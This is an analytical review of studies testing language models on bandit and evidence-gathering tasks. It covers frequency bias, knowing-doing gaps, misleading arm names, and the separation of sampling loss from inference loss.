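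With ten arms, though, stopping early reduced the models' reward. When the experimenters made them try every arm once at the start, regret fell for all three model sizes, and Schmied and colleagues noted in their 2025 version that the 27B model came close to UCB. That model could evidently use the evidence fairly well once it had it. With 20 arms, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, even without being made to try every arm. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game. But the prompt states that there are 50 rounds, so a player has good reason not to use 20 of them to try each arm once.

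### Copying the most frequent choice

To test for copying, Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random play with ten buttons and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. They measured how likely the model was to name each button next. A choice counts as "frequent" if the model picks the button that appears most often in the history when another has a better record. These were 96% of the 2B model's choices and 14% of the 27B model's. More repetition made the 2B model's probabilities more concentrated on particular buttons and spread the 27B model's more evenly.

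Frequency bias, as they call it, is a much clearer error than low coverage. The most-pressed button offers the least new information and another button has paid better, so neither exploration nor exploitation justifies pressing it. The habit may arise because language models learn by predicting how a text continues. After a long run of "blue", another "blue" is a likely continuation whatever the rewards were. This could also explain why Llama 3.1 8B seems to have pressed a single button throughout each game in *DORA Explorer*.

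The 27B model mostly escaped this bias but chose greedily instead, so its failures need a different explanation.

### Scoring "knowing" and "doing"

The prompt for the knowing-doing test asks the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a value for every button and choose accordingly. Only the 27B model took the test, because the smaller ones had trouble with the calculation and the answer format. It played 64 games of 50 rounds, or 3,200 decisions, and could write up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces) for each decision.

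A program extracted the UCB values from the model's reasoning and compared them with the true ones. For the "knowing" score, it counted the reasoning as correct if both sets of values ranked the same button highest, even if the model's numbers were wrong. For "doing", it classed the model's choice as optimal if the button had the highest true UCB value, as greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried, and as other in all remaining cases.

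Suppose that a game has three buttons. The model has pressed red five times, for an average reward of 0.8, and blue three times, for an average of 0.4, but has never pressed orange. In round 9 the UCB values are

red: 0.8 + √(2 ln 9 / 5) = 1.74

blue: 0.4 + √(2 ln 9 / 3) = 1.61

orange: infinite, because the formula divides by zero presses.

If the model writes 1.5 for red, 1.4 for blue and infinity for orange, its reasoning counts as correct because orange has the highest value. Pressing orange then counts as optimal, pressing red as greedy and pressing blue as "other".

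Suppose the model presses orange and receives 0.1. In round 10 the UCB values are 1.76 for red, 1.64 for blue and 2.25 for orange. Red still has the best average, but pressing it now counts as "other" because orange has the highest UCB value among the buttons tried. Once a player has tried every button, the highest UCB value among the tried buttons is also the highest overall, so no choice can count as "greedy".

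The final version of the paper gives these shares of all decisions, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

| Reasoning | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Schmied and colleagues give the share of correct reasoning as 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix, but the shares in the table add up to 90%. Among decisions with correct reasoning, 64% were greedy and only 24% were optimal. The paper gives the greedy share as 58%, but that is a share of all decisions.

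Greedy choices make up 65% of all decisions, so the model must have had at least one untried button in at least that many. In those rounds, the model can reason correctly without arithmetic, just by recognising that an untried button ranks first. The test also counts the same omission again in every round. A model that tries six of ten buttons in the first six rounds and then always presses the best of them makes 44 greedy choices, all from one failure to keep testing. The 3,200 decisions therefore contain far fewer separate failures than greedy choices, and the test largely measures low coverage a second time. It also shows that the model left buttons untried even after writing that they had the highest values.

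Schmied and colleagues print one of the model's replies. The model has pressed blue four times and green seven times, and has not tried the other buttons. It gives blue a value of 1.17 and green a value of 1.47, but the formula yields 1.59 and 1.62. It also gives the untried buttons a value of infinity, with the note "We'll explore these later". It then labels green as the button with the highest value and presses it.

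In this reply, the model's action follows from its written conclusion, but the model made a mistake earlier, when it compared the values. Its note about exploring later also suggests that it was following a different plan. The test groups such cases with those in which a model names the right button and presses another. An experimenter could separate the two by asking the model to name the button with the highest value before it chooses.

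Misreading of the instructions is a less likely cause, because Schmied and colleagues reported similar results with stronger prompts, including one with a hint that an infinite value always wins.

### What the test asks a model to know

The prompt tells the model to use the UCB formula, so correct reasoning shows that the model can begin a procedure it was given. It does not show that the model would have chosen UCB itself, or that it predicts the untried button is worth pressing. A model that departs from UCB has failed to follow the instruction, but the test does not show whether it has also acted against its own judgement, because the test does not measure that judgement.

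A weaker model may fail at the calculation itself. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the bandit test on Qwen2.5-7B with three arms, and the model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of decisions. Guessing would identify the top arm about a third of the time, so the low figure suggests that the model skipped the calculation or made systematic errors. When it reasoned correctly, it chose the right arm 41.6% of the time. Researchers have also measured knowing-doing rates in other settings, including inventory control.

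Wang and colleagues had also trained a version of this model to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan before acting. On the bandit test, it reasoned correctly in 16.5% of decisions and chose correctly in 50.3% of those. Its gap between reasoning and choice may be smaller than the original model's, but the two are hard to compare because the models reasoned correctly on different decisions. Over all decisions, the share with both correct reasoning and a correct choice was 8.3%, up from 5.7% for the original model. Most of both models' failures came from errors in the calculation.

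### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses, though the word "gap" also suggests that the model first reaches a conclusion in writing and then fails to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, examined this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction.

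The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a direction, the preference had nearly always settled before that commitment, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Much of the later reasoning may therefore do little to change the choice. However, when Okcu and colleagues replaced the unfinished reasoning with text from another decision, the forced choice followed the new text, so the written reasoning does influence the choice at least in part.

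No one has tested whether Gemma's choices depend on the UCB values it writes out. An experimenter could change those values so that a different button had the highest one, and see whether the choice changed too. If it did not, the values would be a poor guide to how the model chose.

Okcu and colleagues also measured a gap without imposing a formula. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its past choices. The gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus that of the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 afterwards.

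This is closer to what "knowing" should mean, since it is meant to use the model's own beliefs and goals. But the estimated values predicted new choices poorly. They got only 29% right before reasoning and 45% afterwards, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two averages hard to compare. Three examples give more direct evidence. In each, the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way.

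### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues tried to correct Gemma's faults with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that led to high rewards. The 2B and 9B models played bandit games and wrote their own reasoning. They received the game's rewards, with a penalty of 5 for any reply that did not name a valid button.

After 30,000 training updates, the 2B model's coverage of ten arms had risen by 12 percentage points, to about 50%. Copying also declined, with the share of frequent choices falling from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions and from 96% to 67% across all histories. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret.

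Written reasoning was important to these gains. The 2B model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that could reason. Doubling the reasoning limit to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model.

Training generally lowered regret, but Schmied and colleagues note in the appendix that the 9B model did better without it in one comparison. They suggest that 50 rounds may have been too few for the extra exploration to help.

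They also credit the training with narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure this directly. They gave the knowing-doing test only to the 27B model and trained only the two smaller ones. Most errors in the test come from leaving buttons untried, so more exploration would probably raise the share of optimal choices even if the model's actions matched its computations no more closely than before.

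### When it pays to depart from UCB

Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as optimal, although it is not the best policy for a game of 50 rounds. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to imitate UCB on five-armed bandits. Some models learned from worked examples of the calculation. Others received a reward of 1 whenever they chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise, with no guidance on how to reason. The models imitated a version of UCB whose bonus is about a third as large as the one in the worked round above.

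The table gives results for the 7B models over 64 games of 300 rounds, with the same kind of rewards as in Schmied and colleagues' main setting. The suffix failures cover rounds 50 to 300.

| Player | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best arm chosen, 300 rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
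| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Qwen, worked examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |

The trained models slightly outscored UCB, the policy they had learned from. A lead of 0.01 over 64 games could easily be luck, but Chen and colleagues report that the models' regret was as low as UCB's or lower in every environment they tested. Exploiting more than UCB evidently didn't hurt their performance on average.

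The training reward helps explain why they did so. UCB picks the arm with the best average in 83% of the first 50 rounds and in 95% of 300 rounds, so a model rewarded for matching UCB can get most of the reward by always choosing that arm.

The model rewarded for matching UCB also changed the formula. In 98% of its reasoning it used

average reward + C √(ln(n + 1) / n),

where n is the number of times it had pulled that arm and C is a constant. Unlike UCB's bonus, this one does not grow while an arm lies idle. With C = 0.5, an arm with two pulls has a UCB bonus of 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300. Under the model's formula the bonus stays at 0.37, so an arm that starts badly may never get another chance. The model did not follow this formula strictly either. It often miscalculated, and when it departed from the formula, it chose the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.

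The knowing-doing test would count many of these choices as failures, even though they did not lower the average reward. The risk is in suffix failures. The greedy policy earned as much as UCB over 50 rounds but had suffix failures in 16 games, compared with two for UCB. The model rewarded for matching UCB had them in five games, too few to show a real difference from UCB.

Chen and colleagues' greedy policy chose greedily in exactly 90% of the first 50 rounds, which is consistent with it first trying each of the five arms once. Their evidence concerns how much to explore after that, so it does not justify leaving buttons untried, as Gemma did.

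In the worked round, leaving orange untried is a mistake. Suppose the player knows how the means and the noise are distributed. Red has averaged 0.8 over five presses, but its expected reward is 0.67, because the estimate should be pulled toward the overall mean of 0. Orange's expected reward is 0. In round 9, with 42 rounds left, pressing orange once and then staying with whichever of the two looks better earns about 2.0 more in total, on average, than pressing red every time.

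If the records were the same in round 50, UCB would still choose orange. But the player would have no later round in which to use what the press revealed, and would earn 0.67 less on average than by choosing red. Red would be the best choice, yet the test would count it as a greedy failure. With these records, trying orange once stops raising the expected total reward when about 11 rounds remain.

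A fairer score would measure the expected reward each choice gives up, given the evidence and the number of rounds left. Some training methods already avoid treating a known algorithm as the right answer. The 2026 paper *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes one that repeatedly trains a model on its own low-regret games, including the reasoning it wrote. A model trained this way can depart from UCB without penalty when doing so lowers its regret.

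## When button names change what a model tries

The quality of a choice depends on what the player had reason to expect before the first press. Most of the experiments so far used button names that give no hint of the reward, such as colours. Even so, Gemma 27B tried more buttons when numbers replaced the colours. *Semantic Bandits* uses names that do seem to reveal which button is best.

### Adding names to the problem

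*Semantic Bandits* adds a scenario and a name for every arm to an ordinary bandit. The scenario is an abstract bandit, a farm with three fields, or a shop that recommends clothes. UCB uses only rewards, so renaming the arms can't change its choices. A language model also reads the names, and the paper counts any influence they have as a departure from sound, reward-driven choice.

Each game has three arms and lasts ten rounds. In the main setting, the arms give fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, although the prompt describes the rewards as random draws around an unknown mean. The model receives the history as a summary.

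The names come in four kinds:

- reward ranks, such as "Highest Reward"
- adjectives, such as "excellent" and "awful"
- names that call on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", or garments that do or don't suit the user's climate
- random six-character strings, which serve as the control

Helpful names match the true order of the rewards. Misleading ones swap the names of the best and worst arms.

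The table shows regret in the clothing scenario as a share of the maximum, averaged over ten games. UCB scores 0.15, a loss of 75 out of a possible 500, because it tries each arm once and then stays with the best.

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Garments, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
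| Garments, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

OLMo and Qwen have similar scores with misleading ranks, but for different reasons. OLMo hardly explored even with random strings. It tried 1.2 arms per game on average, and its regret of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 expected from picking one arm at random and keeping it. The ranks mainly determined which arm OLMo kept. Qwen tried all three arms in every game with random strings but only 1.3 on average with misleading ranks, so the misleading ranks suppressed its exploration.

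Most of the names had little effect on Gemini's choices, but the garment names did affect them. Gemini could reason at any length, while the other two models had a limit of 150 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether longer reasoning made it less susceptible. Names also affected it more in a larger game. In a five-armed test that evidently used rank names, misleading ranks gave it a regret of 0.60 in the abstract scenario, against 0.27 with three arms. The low exploration mentioned earlier, at most three of five arms on average, also comes from that scenario. Gemini tried more than four in the farm and clothing-shop scenarios.

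The scenario also made a difference. In the farm scenario, misleading field names raised Qwen's regret only to 0.28 and left Gemini's at 0.15. By contrast, changing the story in a potion-making task on sunk costs had little effect on models.

### Warnings and negative rewards

The experimenters tried two additions to the prompt. One was a warning that action names "may be misleading and are not guaranteed to correlate with reward". The other combined this warning with an instruction to explore.

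With misleading ranks in the clothing scenario, the warning lowered Qwen's regret from 0.90 to 0.78 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.87. Adding the instruction lowered them further, to 0.19 and 0.25. This shows that both models can try the other arms, but with the instruction they no longer have to decide to do so themselves. For Gemini, the warning alone was enough to cut regret from 0.56 to 0.18 with misleading garments, and adding the instruction raised it to 0.25. But the warning raised Qwen's regret with misleading field names from 0.28 to 0.45. With ten games per condition, some of these differences may be luck.

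Changing the format of the history also had a large effect. In the farm scenario with misleading field names, Qwen's regret was 0.82 with a raw list of past rounds and 0.28 with the summary. Some of the apparent trust in names may therefore come from difficulty reading the rewards.

Making the rewards negative weakened the effect even without any advice. The experimenters subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, but with misleading ranks in the clothing scenario, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38.

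A player who takes the names seriously might behave this way. If "Highest Reward" pays 25 and the prompt gives no scale, the name could still be accurate, because 25 could be the most that any arm pays. A payment of −75 looks more suspicious to someone who expects positive rewards. But the models may also simply tend to leave an arm after any negative number. With helpful ranks, Qwen's regret rose from 0.01 to 0.14 when the rewards turned negative, because it tested the other arms even though it had started with the best one.

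### Regret that follows from a prior

A model that treats a name as evidence may choose well given its prior, even if that prior is wrong. Suppose an attractive name gives the model a Beta(8,2) prior for an arm's chance of paying out, which is equivalent to starting with a uniform prior and seeing seven successes and one failure. The expected chance is 0.8, but the true chance is 0.3. The model's estimate for the other arm is 0.5, which is correct.

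If the attractive arm pays at exactly its true rate, the player's estimate after n pulls is

(8 + 0.3n) / (10 + n),

which falls below 0.5 only after more than 15 pulls. With a uniform prior the estimate would be (1 + 0.3n) / (2 + n), which is below 0.5 from the first pull.

In a real game, rewards arrive unevenly. The player with the Beta(8,2) prior switches once failures outnumber successes by seven, which takes 17.5 pulls on average. A player with a uniform prior who starts with the same arm switches after an average of 2.5 pulls. Each pull adds 0.2 to expected regret, for totals of 3.5 and 0.5. Both players apply Bayes' rule perfectly, so the difference of 3.0 comes entirely from their priors.

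The prior justifies staying with the attractive arm for only a limited number of pulls. About 97% of such players would have switched by the 40th pull. An optimal player might stay a little longer, since the arm's value is still uncertain and could be higher than estimated. An agent that keeps pulling the arm long after that is probably updating too slowly or acting against its own estimate.

The test is also harsher than the games the player's prior describes. If the means of arms with attractive names followed a Beta(8,2) distribution, only about one such arm in 2,300 would have a mean of 0.3 or less. An experimenter who deliberately gives the attractive name to a bad arm creates this rare case every time.

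An unattractive name can keep a player from ever trying the best arm. Suppose the name gives an arm a Beta(2,8) prior, with a mean reward of 0.2, while the alternative is known to have a mean reward of 0.5. Trying the arm once lowers expected reward by 0.3. Even if that one pull revealed the arm's true mean, the information would raise expected reward by only 0.00117 per later round, so it could not make up the loss with fewer than 256 rounds left. In a game of 100 rounds, the optimal player with this prior therefore never chooses the arm. If the arm's true mean is 0.7, the player has a suffix failure and a regret of 20, even though it made no error in updating or choice.

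*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example of Thompson sampling with a poor prior. In a game of T rounds, safe arms pay 1/2, and the player starts out believing that each risky arm has only a 1/T² chance of paying 3/4. The chance that the player ever tries a risky arm is then on the order of 1/T. If the risky arms do pay 3/4, the average loss per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves for a special case that worst-case regret under a poor prior grows as √(T/p), where p is the prior probability of the true model, so making p a hundred times smaller can make regret ten times larger.

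Failing to switch arms late in a game points to poor updating or poor choice only if the agent keeps pulling an arm whose rewards are lower than it expected. The misleading games in *Semantic Bandits* also give the best arm the worst name, so a player that trusts the names has little reason to try it.

One of Gemini's games shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The user lived in a cold climate, and Gemini had tried a flannel shirt, which gave a reward of 25, and a midweight T-shirt, which gave 50. It refused to try the tank top, which would have given 75, because of the cold. The refusal looks like the effect of a strong prior, but Gemini also failed to apply what the flannel shirt's result implied about the tank top. The flannel shirt should have been the best choice for a cold climate, yet it did worse than the T-shirt, which casts doubt on the idea that warmer clothes earn higher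 rewards. Gemini later went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that two trials were too few and that the shirt suited the weather. The summary gave only averages, so Gemini could not see directly that the rewards had no noise, which makes a third trial more reasonable than it looks.

### Separating the prior from the learning

The main control in *Semantic Bandits* uses random strings as button names, and it shows that Qwen can explore this game well when the names offer no guidance. But neutral names can still bias a model's first choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI almost always began with arm X when the choices were X and Y, even though both gave rewards equally often. Models can also learn without meaningful names. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), models still learned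 from rewards when numbered placeholders replaced the answer labels, although learning was harder.

A second control, which *Semantic Bandits* doesn't include, would be to tell the model that a program assigned the names at random. The paper's warning doesn't rule out that names are usually right, so a model can accept it and still favour "Highest Reward". If a model understood and believed that the names were random, it would expect the same from every arm, and any remaining preference would be an error. An experimenter could also state the prior, as *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) does by describing a Beta(1,1) prior for each arm in words.

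The experimenters also didn't ask the models what reward they expected from each arm. Asking before the first press would measure the prior, and asking again after each reward would show how well the model revised it. Given earlier results, either the prior or the updating could be at fault. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attributed most of the models' errors with biased coins to poor priors and found their updates broadly sound. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports inaccurate updates in both of its test environments, across model families and release years.

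With a measured prior, an experimenter could use a Bayesian player that starts with the model's expectations as a fair reference. In the worked example this player has an expected regret of 3.5, so only regret above 3.5 would count against the model's learning or choices. *Semantic Bandits* compares its models only with UCB, which doesn't use the names. Su, Ho and Gureckis come closer to a fair reference in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, where they give players a verbal hint about a bandit and compare them with a Bayesian learner that uses the same hint. Both people and Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human behaviour, converged with this learner.

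Psychologists have also separated biased learning from biased choice without asking people what they believed. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) falsely told people that one symbol had the best chance of being correct. People slowly learned to avoid it over 240 training rounds. But when later choosing between it and another symbol that had been correct equally often, they favoured the recommended symbol by odds of almost five to one.

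Tardiff and colleagues then fitted several learning models to the choices. In one, people gave too much weight to the symbol's successes and too little to its failures. In another, which fitted best, they learned its value normally but added a fixed bonus when choosing. Unlike the effect of a prior, such a bonus doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. The same analysis of a language model's choices could show whether an arm's name acts as a prior or a fixed bonus.

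### Whether a model should ignore the names

Arguably, all regret caused by button names counts as a failure. The prompt describes arms with unknown means, and in one scenario it calls the task a three-armed bandit. Understanding such a task includes knowing that the labels are arbitrary, just as understanding an algebra problem includes knowing that x could have been called y.

This objection is strongest for the adjectives, since "excellent" is not a plausible fact about a slot machine's lever. It is weaker for the ranks, because an experimenter who misleadingly names an arm "Highest Reward" has in effect told the model something false. In the clothing scenario, the prompt also gives the user's climate, which is useful only for judging the garments. Misleading ranks and garments harmed Qwen and Gemini more than misleading adjectives did, so the names that influenced them most were the ones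 most reasonable to treat as information. OLMo is an exception, since misleading adjectives gave it a regret of 0.90 in the clothing scenario.

Names are usually informative outside the laboratory. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models can help explore large sets of options with meaningful descriptions by suggesting good candidates. People rely on appearances in the same way. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, had people play versions of a simple game that looked different but had the same rules. The normal version took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the objects and 6.1 minutes when the objects had misleading appearances, such as coins in place of enemies.

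How much a learner gains from its expectations depends on how often they are right. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (*Jump Start or False Start?*, 2026) used a language model to predict people's choices in surveys, trained a bandit algorithm on these predictions and then let it learn from the real answers. When the predictions matched people's preferences reasonably well, this head start still helped after the experimenters reversed up to about 30% of the predictions. The benefit disappeared at around 40%, and beyond 50% the algorithm did worse than one that started with no predictions. When the predictions were systematically wrong, the head start could hurt even without reversals.

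A player can also trust the names and still test them. Suppose a player in the ten-round game knows that the arms give 75, 50 and 25 points above some unknown baseline, and that the ranks are either all correct or reversed. After one press of "Highest Reward", trying "Intermediate Reward" loses 25 points if the ranks are correct. If they are reversed, it gains 25 points at once and 50 in each of the eight remaining rounds, for a total of 425. The test is worthwhile unless the player is more than 94% sure that the ranks are correct. OLMo never tried this test in ten games of the clothing scenario with misleading ranks.

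## Gathering evidence and using it, scored separately

In an ordinary bandit task, gathering evidence poorly and using it poorly both lower the same total reward. Guiomar and colleagues designed a task in which the presses earn nothing and only a final answer counts. This let them score how well evidence was gathered separately from how well it was used.

### Finding the biased button

The task has four buttons, A to D. One shows red with probability 0.9, while the others show red or green with equal probability. The player presses one button per round for between 2 and 15 rounds, then names the button it thinks is biased towards red. A right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. In every round each button has an even chance of being blocked, though at least one always stays available. When a player's favourite is blocked, the button it picks instead helps to show whether it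 was following the evidence or repeating itself.

Before any presses, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is biased) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375.

A second red raises this to 0.519. A red and a green, in either order, lower it to 0.107. A green counts for much more than a red because the biased button rarely shows green. Compared with an untried button, each red multiplies A's odds by 1.8 and each green divides them by 5, so it takes three reds to make up for one green.

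Suppose A has shown red once, one round remains and all the buttons are available. Pressing B can't improve the answer. Even if B also shows red, it only draws level with A, so the chance of a right answer stays at 0.375. If the player presses A again, it sees red with probability 0.65, and A rises to 0.519. Otherwise A drops to 0.107 and the player names one of the other buttons, each of which now has a probability of 0.298. The expected chance of a right answer is

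0.65 × 0.519 + 0.35 × 0.298 = 0.442,

so pressing A again is better.

Guiomar and colleagues used dynamic programming to show that the same rule is optimal for every game length in their task: press the available button most likely to be biased, and at the end name the most likely one. This policy succeeds in 41.7% of two-round games and 83.4% of 15-round games, and averages 67.8% over all lengths.

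The rule is a form of greedy play, but it is less likely to get stuck here than in an ordinary bandit because the player knows the probabilities of red. A wrong favourite shows green half the time, and each green divides its odds by five, so it soon stops being the favourite. A model that presses the wrong buttons may therefore be exploring too much rather than too little. With a weaker bias or fewer blocked buttons, however, the rule can fall short of the optimum by up to 0.23 percentage points.

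### The hybrid agent

To split an agent's score, Guiomar and colleagues keep the presses it made and the colours it saw, but replace its final answer with the most probable button given that evidence. This produces a hybrid, in which the agent gathers the evidence and a program uses it. The two losses are

sampling loss = optimal success − hybrid success

inference loss = hybrid success − agent's success.

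The hybrid answers perfectly, so only its presses can make it do worse than the optimal agent. The hybrid and the real agent have the same evidence, so they can differ only in their final answers.

For example, in a two-round game with no blocked buttons, the optimal agent succeeds 44% of the time. Suppose another agent always presses A and then B, and names a button at random. This agent succeeds 25% of the time, while the hybrid would succeed 40% of the time with the same evidence. The agent's sampling loss is therefore 4 percentage points (44 − 40), and its inference loss is 15 (40 − 25).

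### People and models

Forty-six people each completed the 100-game protocol. They found the biased button in about 61% of games, with individual rates from roughly 37% to 77%. Their sampling loss was 1.5 points and their inference loss was 5.8, so they gathered evidence almost optimally, and most of the points they lost were lost when answering.

Guiomar and colleagues also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort. This made 36 conditions, each with at least 1,400 games. The table gives the losses in percentage points for five of the eight models and the average for all eight.

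| Model | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, high effort | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of eight | 8.1 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

Extended reasoning lowered inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models' success rose by about 40 points between two-round and 15-round games, close to the optimal agent's gain of 41.7. Models limited to a one-token answer gained only about 3 points. Centaur, which matched a Bayesian learner in the instructed bandit task, performed near chance in these games.

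All 36 model conditions had a higher sampling loss than people. The difference was statistically significant for every condition except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, which lost 2.8 points. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gap, because gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

The two losses have very different ranges, though. An agent that samples perfectly but answers at random loses 43 points, while one that presses buttons at random but answers perfectly loses much less, only 2 points in a two-round game. GPT-5 at low effort pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, yet its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. A 3.0-point drop in sampling loss is therefore a bigger improvement than it looks. Extended reasoning removed 37% of the models' average sampling loss, compared with 79% of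 their inference loss.

The improvement in sampling looks even larger on another measure from Guiomar and colleagues. They calculated how likely each chosen button was to be the biased one, given the evidence at the time. Extended reasoning raised this probability by 18 points for presses and 21 points for final answers.

A model can do worse than random pressing by sticking to one button. It would then succeed at most half the time, because even if it was certain that its button was unbiased, it would have to guess among the other three. Models could also waste a round by choosing a blocked button, which the interface prevented people from doing. The contrast between the two losses remained when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with invalid presses, but that check doesn't address the gap between models and people.

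The figures for single models are also noisy. With 2,800 games, chance typically moves a sampling loss by about 0.9 points, so GPT-5's fall from 7.3 to 6.4 may be due to chance. Averaging the hybrid's probability of being right instead of counting its right answers would estimate the same loss with less noise.

### Four ways to depart from the optimal agent

To find out how the agents went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a behavioural model to each agent's choices. The model describes how the agent differs from the optimal agent in memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of blocked buttons.

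The strategy part determines how strongly the evidence guides a choice. If the agent remembers everything, the probability that it names button k at the end is proportional to

b(k) × p(k)^κ,

where p(k) is the correct posterior, b(k) is a fixed preference for that button and κ measures decisiveness. With κ = 0 the agent ignores the evidence. With κ = 1 and no preference among the buttons, it names each one as often as that button is likely to be right. As κ grows, it approaches the optimal rule of always naming the most likely button.

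Presses follow a similar formula, but the exponent starts low and rises to a maximum, m, in the last round. The formula also gives extra weight to the button the agent pressed most recently and less weight to blocked buttons.

For people, κ and m are both about 1.7, so by the last round they press about as decisively as they answer. For the eight models at high effort, κ is between 1.6 and 2.1, but m is between 0.4 and 0.8. For example, one button might have shown two reds and have a posterior of 0.519, against 0.160 for each of the others. An agent with GPT-5 mini's values and no button preferences would name that button 78% of the time but press it only 43% of the time, even in the last round.

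The memory part gives old and new results different weights. In the fit for gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the second result in a game counts only a tenth as much as the first. At high effort, even the fifteenth result counts about half as much as the first. People, by contrast, mildly forget older results, so after 15 presses their oldest result counts about a third as much as the latest.

The fits also show preferences unrelated to evidence. GPT-5 mini preferred pressing A over D by about 26 to 1 at low effort and by less than 3 to 1 at high effort.

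Guiomar and colleagues simulated how each fault affects the losses by starting with the model fitted to the optimal agent and changing one part at a time. Making the final answer less decisive raised inference loss by 39 points and did not change sampling loss. Making the presses less responsive to evidence raised only sampling loss, by 7 points, and weakening the avoidance of blocked buttons raised it by 5. Poor memory raised inference loss by 17 to 21 points and sampling loss by 3 to 4.

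Sampling loss can include errors of inference, because an agent that has lost track of which button leads can't deliberately press it. The hybrid corrects only the final answer, not the beliefs behind the earlier presses. Across the 36 model conditions, memory accounted for 27% of the variation in sampling loss and m for 8%. These shares are rough, since games simulated from the fits reproduced the agents' sampling losses less well than their inference losses.

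### Reading the choice from gpt-oss-20b's activations

Guiomar and colleagues also looked for the fitted memory and strategy inside gpt-oss-20b. They recorded its internal activations in 50 games at each level of effort and trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the model's choice from those activations. Each probe worked well at the level of effort it was trained on (R² above 0.8) but failed at the other.

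They then followed one 15-round game in which the evidence favoured C at first and A from round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away in round 12 from the average pattern for choosing C, and settled near the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, the activations stayed near the pattern for C throughout. The fitted memories predict this difference.

This evidence is weaker than the behavioural results because it is correlational and the comparison over time comes from a single game. The experimenters also averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning, which often include the letter it is about to choose. A probe could predict the choice from that letter even if the model had no internal estimate of the probabilities.

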